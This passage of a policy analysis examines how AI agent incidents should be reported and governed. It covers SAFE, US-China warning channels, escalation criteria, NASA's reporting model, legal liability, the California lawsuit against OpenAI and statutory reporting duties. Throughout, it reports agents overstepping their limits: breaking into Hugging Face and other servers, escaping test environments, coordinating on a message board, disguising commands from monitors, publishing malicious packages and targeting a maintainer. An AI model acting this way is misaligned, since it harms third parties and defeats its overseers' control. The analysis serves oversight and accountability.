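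Accascina would allow the organisation involved to correct errors. Factual disputes are straightforward to settle because the supplier can produce its log. If a disagreement about causes cannot be resolved quickly, the exchange should publish both explanations with the evidence for each. It should also tell everyone who has used the entry what has changed, since a company that wrote a detection rule for an agent copying one file may need a different rule for an agent copying three.

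An affected organisation should be able to delay a finding for good reason, but not to block it. The supplier might still be fixing the flaw, or the report might reveal where it keeps customer data. But a supplier may also have left an old account open for years and prefer that nobody learn about it, even though other companies with old accounts would benefit from knowing. A veto would also conflict with the Linux Foundation's principle that no single vendor or part of the industry should control SAFE's findings. A fixed comment period of, say, ten business days, with a limited extension for an unrepaired flaw, would address the legitimate concerns. The exchange could then publish the finding with the supplier's name removed and its objection attached.

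### Warnings between governments

When the operator and the affected organisation are in different countries, the operator can still warn the organisation directly. Governments may need to talk as well, because an intrusion by a stray agent can look like espionage. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry, a quick explanation from the US government might prevent a serious misunderstanding.

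The United States and China announced a channel for such warnings in September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe almost the same arrangement, except that the White House refers to "SI incidents" (for "super intelligence", its preferred term) and the Chinese State Council to "AI incidents". The two countries also set up a regular dialogue, which would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

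The channel still seemed to be under construction that month. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the countries were establishing a direct line for prompt warnings about serious incidents. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), it would cover incidents involving each country's own models. Trump and Xi met again in China in November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports their agreement that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but does not mention the channel. Neither government is known to have used it.

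A government can pass on only what it knows, so a company would first have to tell its own government, which adds a step before the warning goes out. The phrase "each country's models" is also ambiguous. If a German company runs a Chinese open-weight model that breaks into an American server, the model is Chinese, but the Chinese government may know nothing about the incident. A warning also reveals to rivals something about what a country's models can do, which gives the country a reason to keep quiet about the incidents that matter most. The channel would not have helped in the Medicare case, which involved an American company and Australia.

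### A test of escalation criteria

"Serious" needs a definition too, or each government will choose its own. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response.

The criteria work as a flowchart. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause of the incident and whether existing rules exclude the subject, as they may for military systems. Three kinds of event then go straight to escalation, even if nobody has confirmed any harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and loss of control by the developer. For other events, the assessor checks whether earlier incidents share the same root cause and, if so, judges them together. The remaining criteria concern the type and severity of harm,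 whether several countries must act to contain it, whether it does permanent damage across borders, and whether a near miss exposed a weakness that others share.

The researchers applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and varied the facts to see when the result would change.

| Result | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Countries need to coordinate | State-sponsored hackers using Claude Code; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; disinformation planted in AI training data |
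| Alert (2) | Countries should share information or offer help | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
| Discard (3) | No international response | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities about a violent user |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as the hacking campaign. They also covered the Moltbook near miss, in which security researchers took less than three minutes to reach about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm followed, but an attacker could have done much more with the tokens.

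Harm that builds up slowly was harder to classify. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but one image alone might rate only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale. Gomez and colleagues judged the images together and escalated the case. Yet they report that when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4, the threshold for escalation, in any category. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to add these up. Two of the five escalations therefore rest on the researchers' judgement that the harm was severe, which is reasonable, though another assessor could have decided differently.

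The test has other limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. Ten incidents can't represent every kind of risk, and the same people wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and applied the criteria to them. There was no independent list of right answers, so the results don't give an error rate. The exercise is better evidence of where such criteria fail. It showed that many rules apply only after harm is confirmed, although a developer may see its model do something dangerous and be unable to see what happens next. It also showed that rules which treat each incident separately miss repeated failures with a common cause.

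The criteria also leave room for disagreement about agents that exceed their scope. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a loss of control by the developer, which would mean immediate escalation. But the researchers gave only an alert to the test case in which a coding agent, apparently by itself, researched and publicly targeted a maintainer who had rejected its code. The Medicare access could be classified either way. If it counts as a loss of control, the US and Australian governments should have been in contact as soon as OpenAI found it. If not, an assessor would first have to know what the agent saw or changed in the portal.

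## Legal risk and reasons to report

The timetable and the access rules only matter if companies file reports. Suppose the operator of the invented repair agent discovers the agent's login to the supplier's server before the supplier does. If the operator files a report, it also has to tell the supplier, which may sue. A regulator may start asking questions, and customers may go elsewhere. The operator faces these risks alone, but it has already learned to keep old passwords out of project folders, so most of the benefit goes to other companies that learn this from the report.

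Suppose, for illustration, that the lesson is worth $10,000 to each of the other 119 members of a 120-member exchange, or $1.19 million in total, and the operator expects reporting to cost it $200,000. The members as a group would gain almost $1 million after that cost, but the operator would lose money by filing the report. It can still read the other members' reports without filing its own, since nobody knows what it is holding back.

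### When reporting still pays

Silence is risky too, because the incident may come out anyway and the company will then look as if it had something to hide. Let R be the cost of reporting, B whatever the company itself gains from it (such as help from the exchange's analysts), C the cost if the company stays silent and the incident comes out, and q the chance of that happening. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

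R − B < qC, which means q > (R − B) ÷ C.

If reporting costs a company $200,000 and brings it $50,000 of help, while exposure would cost $600,000, reporting makes financial sense when the company puts the chance of exposure above 25%. Some companies will report because they think they should, but a voluntary scheme can't count on that.

The chance of exposure varies widely. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in on its own, but the two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had noticed nothing. The chance is close to zero for near misses, because the supplier's records contain at most a failed login. If the chance is 1% and exposure would cost $100,000, the expected cost of staying silent is $1,000, which is less than a lawyer would charge to read the form, so companies will file near misses only if filing costs them almost nothing.

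A company with many unreported incidents is in a weaker position. If each of 80 incidents has an independent 3% chance of coming out, the chance that at least one does is about 91% (1 − 0.97⁸⁰). The first discovery also prompts people to look for more, as happened with the German wiki.

OpenAI's reports to the European Commission's AI Office fit this reasoning, though they don't prove it. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI told the office about the break-in at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had already made public. It did not report that in May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, the package library for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the law requires may partly explain this.

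### NASA's reporting system

Pilots face a similar choice when they make a mistake that nobody else has noticed. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which SAFE names as its model, has collected their reports since 1976. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the system to the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

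The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a safety reporting programme in 1975. It decided that people would report more freely to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes what happens to a report.

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else fills in a form that includes a strip with their identity.
2. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still on it.
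3. For other reports, NASA's staff can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. They stamp the strip with the time and return it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. Analysts delete everything else that could identify the reporter or the other people involved, and send urgent warnings to the FAA and others who need them.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for these reports or use them in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It may still hear about the mistake from someone else, such as a controller. In that case it can find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if

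- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

In NASA's shorter summary, the ten days run from the event. The FAA's wording is fairer to people who find out late, and SAFE could use it for its own deadlines.

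By April 2026 ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports, and it now generally gets over 10,000 a month. In a 2025 filing, NASA predicts a significant loss of safety data if reporters lose their legal protections. This is plausible, although NASA runs the system and nobody has tried removing the protections. Convenience probably accounts for some of the volume too. NASA expected about 126,000 reports that year, of which airlines would forward 107,100 (85%) from their own reporting systems. Many of the people who filed through their airline had to fill in only one form.

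### How SAFE differs

| Feature | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Individuals | Member organisations |
| Who receives the report | NASA, which does not regulate aviation | The exchange |
| Duty to report | None | Members agree to report certain events |
| Time limit | Ten days, to qualify for the penalty waiver | Four business days |
| Identities | NASA returns the strip and deletes other identifying details | De-identification is a principle without a published procedure |
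| Penalties | The FAA waives fines and suspensions under four conditions | No protection |
| Use of the report in enforcement | The FAA rules it out, except for crimes and accidents | No protection |
| Serious events | NASA forwards crimes and accidents with names attached | Break-ins are a main subject |
| Public account | NASA publishes selected reports without names | Members publish a preliminary report where appropriate |
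| Reports received | More than 2.3 million | None known |

The row on serious events shows a problem with copying ASRS. ASRS's promises cover mistakes that ended without an accident, while SAFE's list starts with unauthorised access to other people's systems. Under NASA's rules, a report about the Hugging Face break-in might well have gone to the authorities with OpenAI's name on it. The aviation precedent therefore supports protecting reports of near misses much more than reports of break-ins.

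NASA's filing also notes that its reports come from individuals, not businesses. A pilot worries mainly about one penalty from one regulator, and that regulator can promise not to impose it. A company may have to deal with several federal agencies, fifty state attorneys general, foreign governments and anyone whose server its agent entered. No single agency can make that promise for all of them.

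SAFE could also accept reports from individual engineers. They are often the first to know about an incident, and a company that expects them to report it has less reason to stay silent. But an engineer who sends a trace to an outsider may be breaking an employment contract, and probably has more to fear from the employer than from any regulator. A gentler arrangement, modelled on the airlines, would have engineers file reports inside the company, which would forward them automatically unless a manager intervened.

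### Evidence that a court can demand

Axios reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, a legal rule that protects those who report incidents from some penalties or from having their reports used against them. TinyFish quotes the draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a procedure called discovery. TinyFish points out that a plaintiff's lawyer would ask for the same traces that a member preserves for other companies.

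Much of this risk exists without SAFE. An American company that expects a lawsuit already has to keep the relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it for deleting logs. But SAFE would make members keep logs of near misses that they would otherwise delete, and write down what went wrong. A written admission such as "We should have blocked outgoing connections" is much more useful to a plaintiff than a long log that an expert has to interpret.

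A near-miss report can also be evidence that a company knew about a danger. Suppose the operator reports in March that one of its agents tried a password it had found, and in May another of its agents uses a found password to get into a bank. If the bank sued, its lawyers could use the March report to argue that the operator knew this might happen. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise against writing near-miss reports, even though they are the ones other companies most need.

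The alliance expects companies to take part anyway, because security firms already share information about threats. Julien Soriano, a vice president at NVIDIA, told Axios that there was "very little pushback". Anthropic's disclosures in July lend this some support, since it published three break-ins without any safe harbour. However, threat sharing usually means telling others about a criminal's tools and addresses, which makes the firm look competent and incriminates someone else. A SAFE report would often describe what the member's own agent did to a third party. The companies most likely to object have stayed out of the alliance, so Soriano may not have heard from them.

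In Mitiga's *SAFE Explained*, co-founder Ariel Parnes argues that SAFE can work only as a learning regime. He says disclosure rules such as the US securities regulator's four-day deadline encourage companies to share the minimum, whereas he expects engineers rather than lawyers to shape discussions in a scheme like SAFE. He is right about what such a scheme needs, but SAFE has its own four-day deadline, and members may have to publish an account within 30 days. It seems very unlikely that a large company would let its engineers file the first report without a lawyer reading it.

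### The investigations and the California lawsuit

Lawyers had good reason to be cautious by the end of 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI for information. ITWeb quoted him as saying that developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks by their models "can and should be held legally accountable". At the end of that month, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories.

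California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. No court has yet tested these claims.

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and that OpenAI had admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had not made that many incidents public. California also argues that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable", partly because OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI had described several such signs in its August report. A confidential near-miss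 report from May about the agents' message board would have given the state even better evidence, because it would have shown what the company knew before the attack.

Yet the state also complains that OpenAI revealed too little. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state describing the company's answers to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI cites its openness in its defence. In a statement reported in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the company says it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations.

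One lawsuit isn't enough to tell whether disclosure helped or hurt OpenAI's position. The suit doesn't name Anthropic or Meta, which have also admitted that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have, but the Hugging Face attack was unusually large. A confidential report couldn't have kept the attack secret, because Hugging Face had announced it first. The case is better evidence that a company's account of an incident can reappear in a complaint against it within three months.

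The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on what counts as one violation. According to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), the state wants $2,500 for each proven violation. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the total is $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. Counting each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack would bring the penalty for that attack alone to $1.75 million, and counting each of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions would bring it to $44 million. A court order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more than any of these penalties.

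Criminal law may also apply. The Institute for Law & AI sees a plausible argument for using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, when agents break into outside systems. The courts would first have to settle difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility. A SAFE member's duty to report does not depend on intent, but the report would probably explain what the staff knew and believed, which a prosecutor would want to know.

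### What US law on threat sharing protects

The United States already has a law meant to make companies less nervous about sharing information, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It allows private organisations to exchange "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government for a cybersecurity purpose. They must first remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. In return, nobody can sue them for sharing indicators in the way the Act allows, and exchanging indicators with other companies does not violate competition law. Regulators may not use the indicators a company gives the federal government as a basis for regulating that company's lawful activities.

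The Act lapsed when its original term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November, at first only until the end of January 2026. A company that wanted to rely on it in late 2026 would need to confirm that a later extension was in force on the day it filed its report.

Congress wrote the Act with human attackers in mind, but it defines a threat mostly by what an action could do to a computer system. The definition covers an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm a system's security, availability, confidentiality or integrity. An agent that breaks into a server without anyone telling it to could meet this definition, though a lawyer might argue that an "effort" requires a person trying to do harm.

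Even if the break-in counts as a threat, much of a SAFE report might not count as an indicator, which is information needed to describe or identify the threat. The flaw that the agent used and the data it took would fit this definition well. The system prompt, the human approvals and the model's training history are less likely to qualify, although analysts need them to find the cause. The false tip to the Philadelphia police and the 20 visa applications would probably fall outside the Act because they involved no attack on a computer system.

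The Act also protects only the sharing of information. The supplier in the hypothetical case could not sue the operator for telling SAFE about the login, but it could still sue over the login.

### Protecting the report but not the conduct

A safe harbour for agent incidents would therefore probably need new legislation. SAFE's members could agree by contract not to use one another's reports in court, which would be worth doing, but the contract would not bind an attorney general or a supplier outside the scheme.

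The main objection to a safe harbour is that it could protect careless companies. Suppose a laboratory could spend $500,000 to isolate its tests, which would reduce the chance of a $10 million judgment against it from 10% to 2%. The expected saving is $800,000, so the isolation is worth the money. If the laboratory could escape the judgment by filing a report within four days, it would save the $500,000 and rely on reporting instead. The owner of the damaged server would also go without compensation, despite never having agreed to the arrangement.

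A safe harbour should cover the report but leave the company responsible for what its agent did. The FAA's promise not to use reports in enforcement works roughly this way, because the FAA can still act on what it learns elsewhere. A similar rule for agents would keep the report and the analysts' comments out of court. A supplier could still sue using its own server log and demand the operator's original trace.

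Lawyers would argue about where the protection ends, because the FAA's rule also covers information derived from a report, and an operator might claim that the supplier learned of the login only because SAFE required a notice. The law should state that this notice and the original logs remain usable as evidence. Daily fingerprints of the logs, if the operator had deposited them with the exchange, would make it easy to show that a log existed before the report.

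Lawmakers could also reduce penalties for companies that report promptly, but the FAA's conditions would need adjustment. Requiring that a violation be inadvertent would exclude almost nobody, because nearly every agent incident is inadvertent on the company's part. A more useful test would be whether the company had taken reasonable precautions or had ignored an earlier warning about the same failure. The five-year rule would be too strict, because a company running thousands of agents could use up its one chance within a week.

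Regulators can offer weaker protection without a new law. Under the EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the AI Office could go further by treating developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and by focusing on monitoring them rather than imposing sanctions. This would cost little and could start soon, but a regulator can change its policy, and private plaintiffs don't have to follow it.

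The exchange could also copy NASA's identity strip, since a court can't make it hand over a name it no longer has. Once analysts had finished their questions, they would return the identity to the member and delete their copy. They could then no longer tell whether one operator kept making the same mistake, which the permanent member number is meant to show. The method would also give an operator little protection after a break-in, because the affected organisation already knows who the operator is.

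Strong legal protection for reports would suit near misses much better. Few people need compensation after a near miss, outsiders rarely discover it, and companies have almost no other reason to report it, so protection would bring in many reports with little harm to anyone's rights. The exception is a company that reports a near miss, fixes nothing and later causes the accident it had been warned about. People injured in that accident could not use the report in court, but they could still use emails in which the company's engineers discussed the problem.

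## Who runs the exchange and who can compel reports

Legal protection makes reporting less risky, but companies can still keep quiet unless someone has the power to make them report. SAFE would not have that power. Companies would join voluntarily and accept its reporting duties when they joined. According to the Linux Foundation, the scheme would not change existing legal obligations.

### SAFE's governance

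The proposal calls for independent governance, with representatives from across the AI industry, and for neutrality among vendors. Governments and standards bodies could only observe. The announcement leaves open who would choose the board, who would pay the analysts and who could dismiss them.

How the exchange is governed matters more than the promise of neutrality. If each member had one vote, NVIDIA could not dominate the exchange, but the many security companies in the alliance could vote as a bloc. These companies sell the kinds of controls that SAFE would recommend, so they could vote for their own products. Most of NVIDIA's post announcing the scheme is about tools that members have built. As a simple precaution, the exchange could bar members from voting on recommendations that favour their own products. It could also describe what a control has to do without naming a product.

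Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who reviewed the scheme for CircleID, sees a larger gap. NASA's reporting system works because a public body with no commercial interest runs it, and SAFE has no equivalent. He compares the draft to the early management of internet names and addresses. A US government paper of 1998 led to private coordination, which worked well technically, but it took until 2016 to settle who had the right to oversee it. Accascina wants international bodies such as the OECD to help define the categories and distribute the lessons, without a veto or access to confidential reports. He wants their role settled before a pilot programme fixes the categories. SAFE would give up little by agreeing to this, and its findings would be easier to accept outside the United States, but it would not help the exchange get a report from an unwilling member.

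### When a member says nothing

If a member's agent broke into a supplier's server and the member filed no report, the exchange would learn of it only from the supplier, a researcher or another member. Justin Philip Flores raised this problem in a comment on Accascina's article. He pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot files a report, but an AI body that depends on volunteered evidence has no similar leverage, and he asked what SAFE could offer. Accascina replied that at a basic level it would offer a common system of record where none now exists, which concedes the point about leverage.

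If an exchange learned that a member had failed to report an incident, it could suspend the member's access to its findings or expel the member. Expulsion would hurt a small operator that relies on what other companies have learned. It would matter less to a large developer that runs many tests of its own, and the exchange would lose all of that developer's future reports.

It might work better to have a senior officer of each member company sign a yearly statement that the company had reported every event it knew of that met SAFE's criteria. Executives who would let a form go unfiled tend to be more careful about signing something false. In the United States, the consumer-protection agency, the FTC, can also treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, as it has with companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programmes. A company that advertised its SAFE membership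 while hiding incidents would run a similar risk. But some cautious companies would refuse to join on these terms.

### What SAFE loses without the largest developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ran the agents in the best-known break-ins of 2026. None of the three has joined SAFE, so it would have received no reports on those break-ins from the companies running the agents. Hugging Face, which is a member, might have reported being attacked, but for the first week it didn't know whose agents were responsible.

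The exchange could still learn a good deal, because many members run agents on models from the absent companies and would report those agents' misbehaviour in ordinary business. But it would miss what happens during training and testing, when developers often switch safeguards off and new kinds of behaviour tend to appear first. It would also lack the evidence that only the developer holds.

The gap in reporting would also distort comparisons between developers. If Microsoft reported its test incidents and OpenAI did not, a table of incidents by developer would make Microsoft look worse because it had reported them.

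*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* recounts that the US railway regulator copied the aviation scheme and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. A trusted operator was evidently not enough to make most companies take part. SAFE starts with a longer list of potential members, but its length is a poor measure of coverage. Five large developers would add more coverage of incidents in testing than a hundred companies that only buy models.

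### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The three absent companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are working on their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed this on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA); "frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan to proceed without government oversight and launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

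Incident reporting is one of its intended tasks. 李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four: supporting outside tests of models before release, setting norms for how developers report safety and security incidents, working out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accrediting auditors. Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak* adds that the companies are considering common rules on which incidents count as serious and what information to share about them. One of its examples, a model unexpectedly gaining access to another system, is also SAFE's main subject.

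As of December 2026, there is no sign of a charter or a reporting rule. Even a finished rule might not create a shared record, because a body can specify what reports must contain without collecting them.

The model for SAFA is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) traces the comparison to a July proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body with US government backing. FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to it, and the securities regulator supervises it. FINRA can fine firms or expel them from the business. Members must report certain events within 30 days of when they knew or should have known about them.

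Without a law or a supervisor, SAFA would resemble FINRA mostly in name, since a developer that disliked a rule could leave. This isn't entirely the companies' choice, because they first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). According to 李's summary, the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

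李 also reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, although SAFA's standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that developers of open models would have to follow rules they had no part in writing. A person who had worked with an earlier industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, was sceptical because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation. SAFE and SAFA were both announced within two months of the July break-ins, which makes that concern hard to dismiss.

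### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, unlike SAFE and SAFA, already has an arrangement that its members use. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that its members signed in March 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot. They share three kinds of information:

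- vulnerabilities, such as ways to bypass a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as people trying to get unauthorised access to a model;
- capabilities of concern, which include offensive hacking and the ability to act autonomously.

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as designing evaluations or preparing for incidents.

A developer that finds its model can escape a certain kind of test environment could report this as a capability of concern. But the agreement has no category for incidents, so a member could describe what its model can do without mentioning whose server the model entered, how long it took anyone to notice or which safeguard failed.

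The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no examples. A team at OpenAI knew about its agents' message board in late May 2026, yet Anthropic, which belonged to the same agreement, searched its own logs only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. If OpenAI sent a warning through the Forum before then, it apparently did not prompt Anthropic to look.

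The brief appeared in May, before the break-ins came to light, and the Forum is not known to have since extended the agreement to agent incidents. The brief recommends that formal reports to governments cover only clearly defined serious events, and that near misses go through voluntary channels. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part triggers a duty to report to a regulator. That concern is reasonable, but telling five competitors about a break-in should not excuse a company from telling the authorities when the law requires it.

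### Three bodies and one incident

In principle, the three bodies could divide the work. SAFA would define a serious incident and the contents of a report, SAFE would collect reports from operators and affected organisations, and the Forum would exchange technical details too dangerous to circulate among 120 companies. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the Forum and the alliance behind SAFE, so they could carry lessons between the two, but the Forum's limits on how members use information might prevent them from sharing what they learn there. None of the three has announced a link with another.

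Without links, the three schemes would duplicate one another. A developer that belonged to all of them might describe the same break-in once for SAFE, again for the Forum and a third time in SAFA's format, in addition to filing the reports that the law requires. American cybersecurity already has this problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a government count of at least 45 reporting requirements at 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates.

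The same study describes a better arrangement at the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, where a company reports a chemical spill or railway accident once and the centre forwards the report to the agencies responsible. A common form for agent incidents could work similarly, with the company choosing which bodies receive it. Automatically forwarding near-miss reports to regulators would be a mistake, since companies would stop filing them.

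### Why joint safety work can break competition law

The members of these bodies are competitors, and US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling a rival that agents are passing messages through a package store does not restrain trade, but more ambitious cooperation carries more legal risk. An agreement to hold back new models until they pass a common test delays products that customers want. An agreement to slow development altogether closely resembles an agreement to limit output, which courts treat severely.

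Standards can also keep rivals out. In the 1980s American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a standards association and vote against approving plastic conduit in its model electrical code. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel companies could be liable, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law. Developers of open models could make a similar complaint if SAFA adopted a safety rule that only closed models could meet.

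In his September essay calling for slower AI development, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the leading laboratories could coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to protect their lead from challengers.

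His suspicion is reasonable where the companies would set the pace of development or decide which models may be sold. It is a much weaker objection to sharing incident reports. Still, an independent analyst should remove commercially sensitive details before any competitor reads a report. This is easier under SAFE's plan to collect reports centrally than it would be if companies exchanged them directly.

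Government supervision would also help. Courts have sometimes held that securities law displaces antitrust law where the securities regulator closely supervises a practice. SAFA could not use that argument without government oversight.

California's November lawsuit accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, a term with a broad meaning in state law. The case does not test whether rivals may cooperate on safety.

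### What the White House Accord settles

On 29 September President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Meta and NVIDIA signed although both had resisted new regulation.

SAFE has no way to check whether a member has left something out of its reports, but an auditor with access to the member's incident logs could compare the two. The accord would need to give auditors that task explicitly. As far as is known, it neither lists reportable events nor sets a reporting deadline.

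The accord is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It does not settle the antitrust question either. A president can influence which cases federal agencies bring but cannot suspend the antitrust laws by signing an agreement with companies, so state attorneys general and private competitors could still sue.

### Reporting duties in law

A legislature can impose duties on companies that would never join a voluntary scheme. California, New York and the European Union have imposed duties on developers of the most capable models.

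| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Much the same developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
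| Which events | Death or injury from tampering with a model, theft of it or loss of control over it; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much the same events | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights. The code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
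| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| By when | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Without undue delay. Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
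| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum European penalty would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for a single violation.

Which events must be reported matters even more. In California, theft of a model or loss of control over it is reportable only if somebody dies or is hurt. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Agents that break into servers and copy files usually cause neither injuries nor damage on that scale, which is consistent with California officials' view that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold.

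Only the provision on deception seems to fit agents in testing. It applies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes evaluations designed to produce such behaviour. Some of OpenAI's agents disguised their commands during a test of hacking rather than of deception, so the exclusion may not apply to them. But a company could still argue that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased.

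In 2025, New York's legislature passed a broader version of its Act that also counted some cases in which a model acted without a user's request, if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's.

The next table gives one reading of which 2026 incidents these laws cover. New York and California share a column because New York's Act did not yet apply, and it would probably have covered the same incidents as California's if it had.

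| Incident | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to California officials | Probably; OpenAI reported it |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | No | Probably, if the breaches count as serious |
| OpenAI's agents flood RubyGems with packages, some malicious | No | Arguable; OpenAI did not report it |
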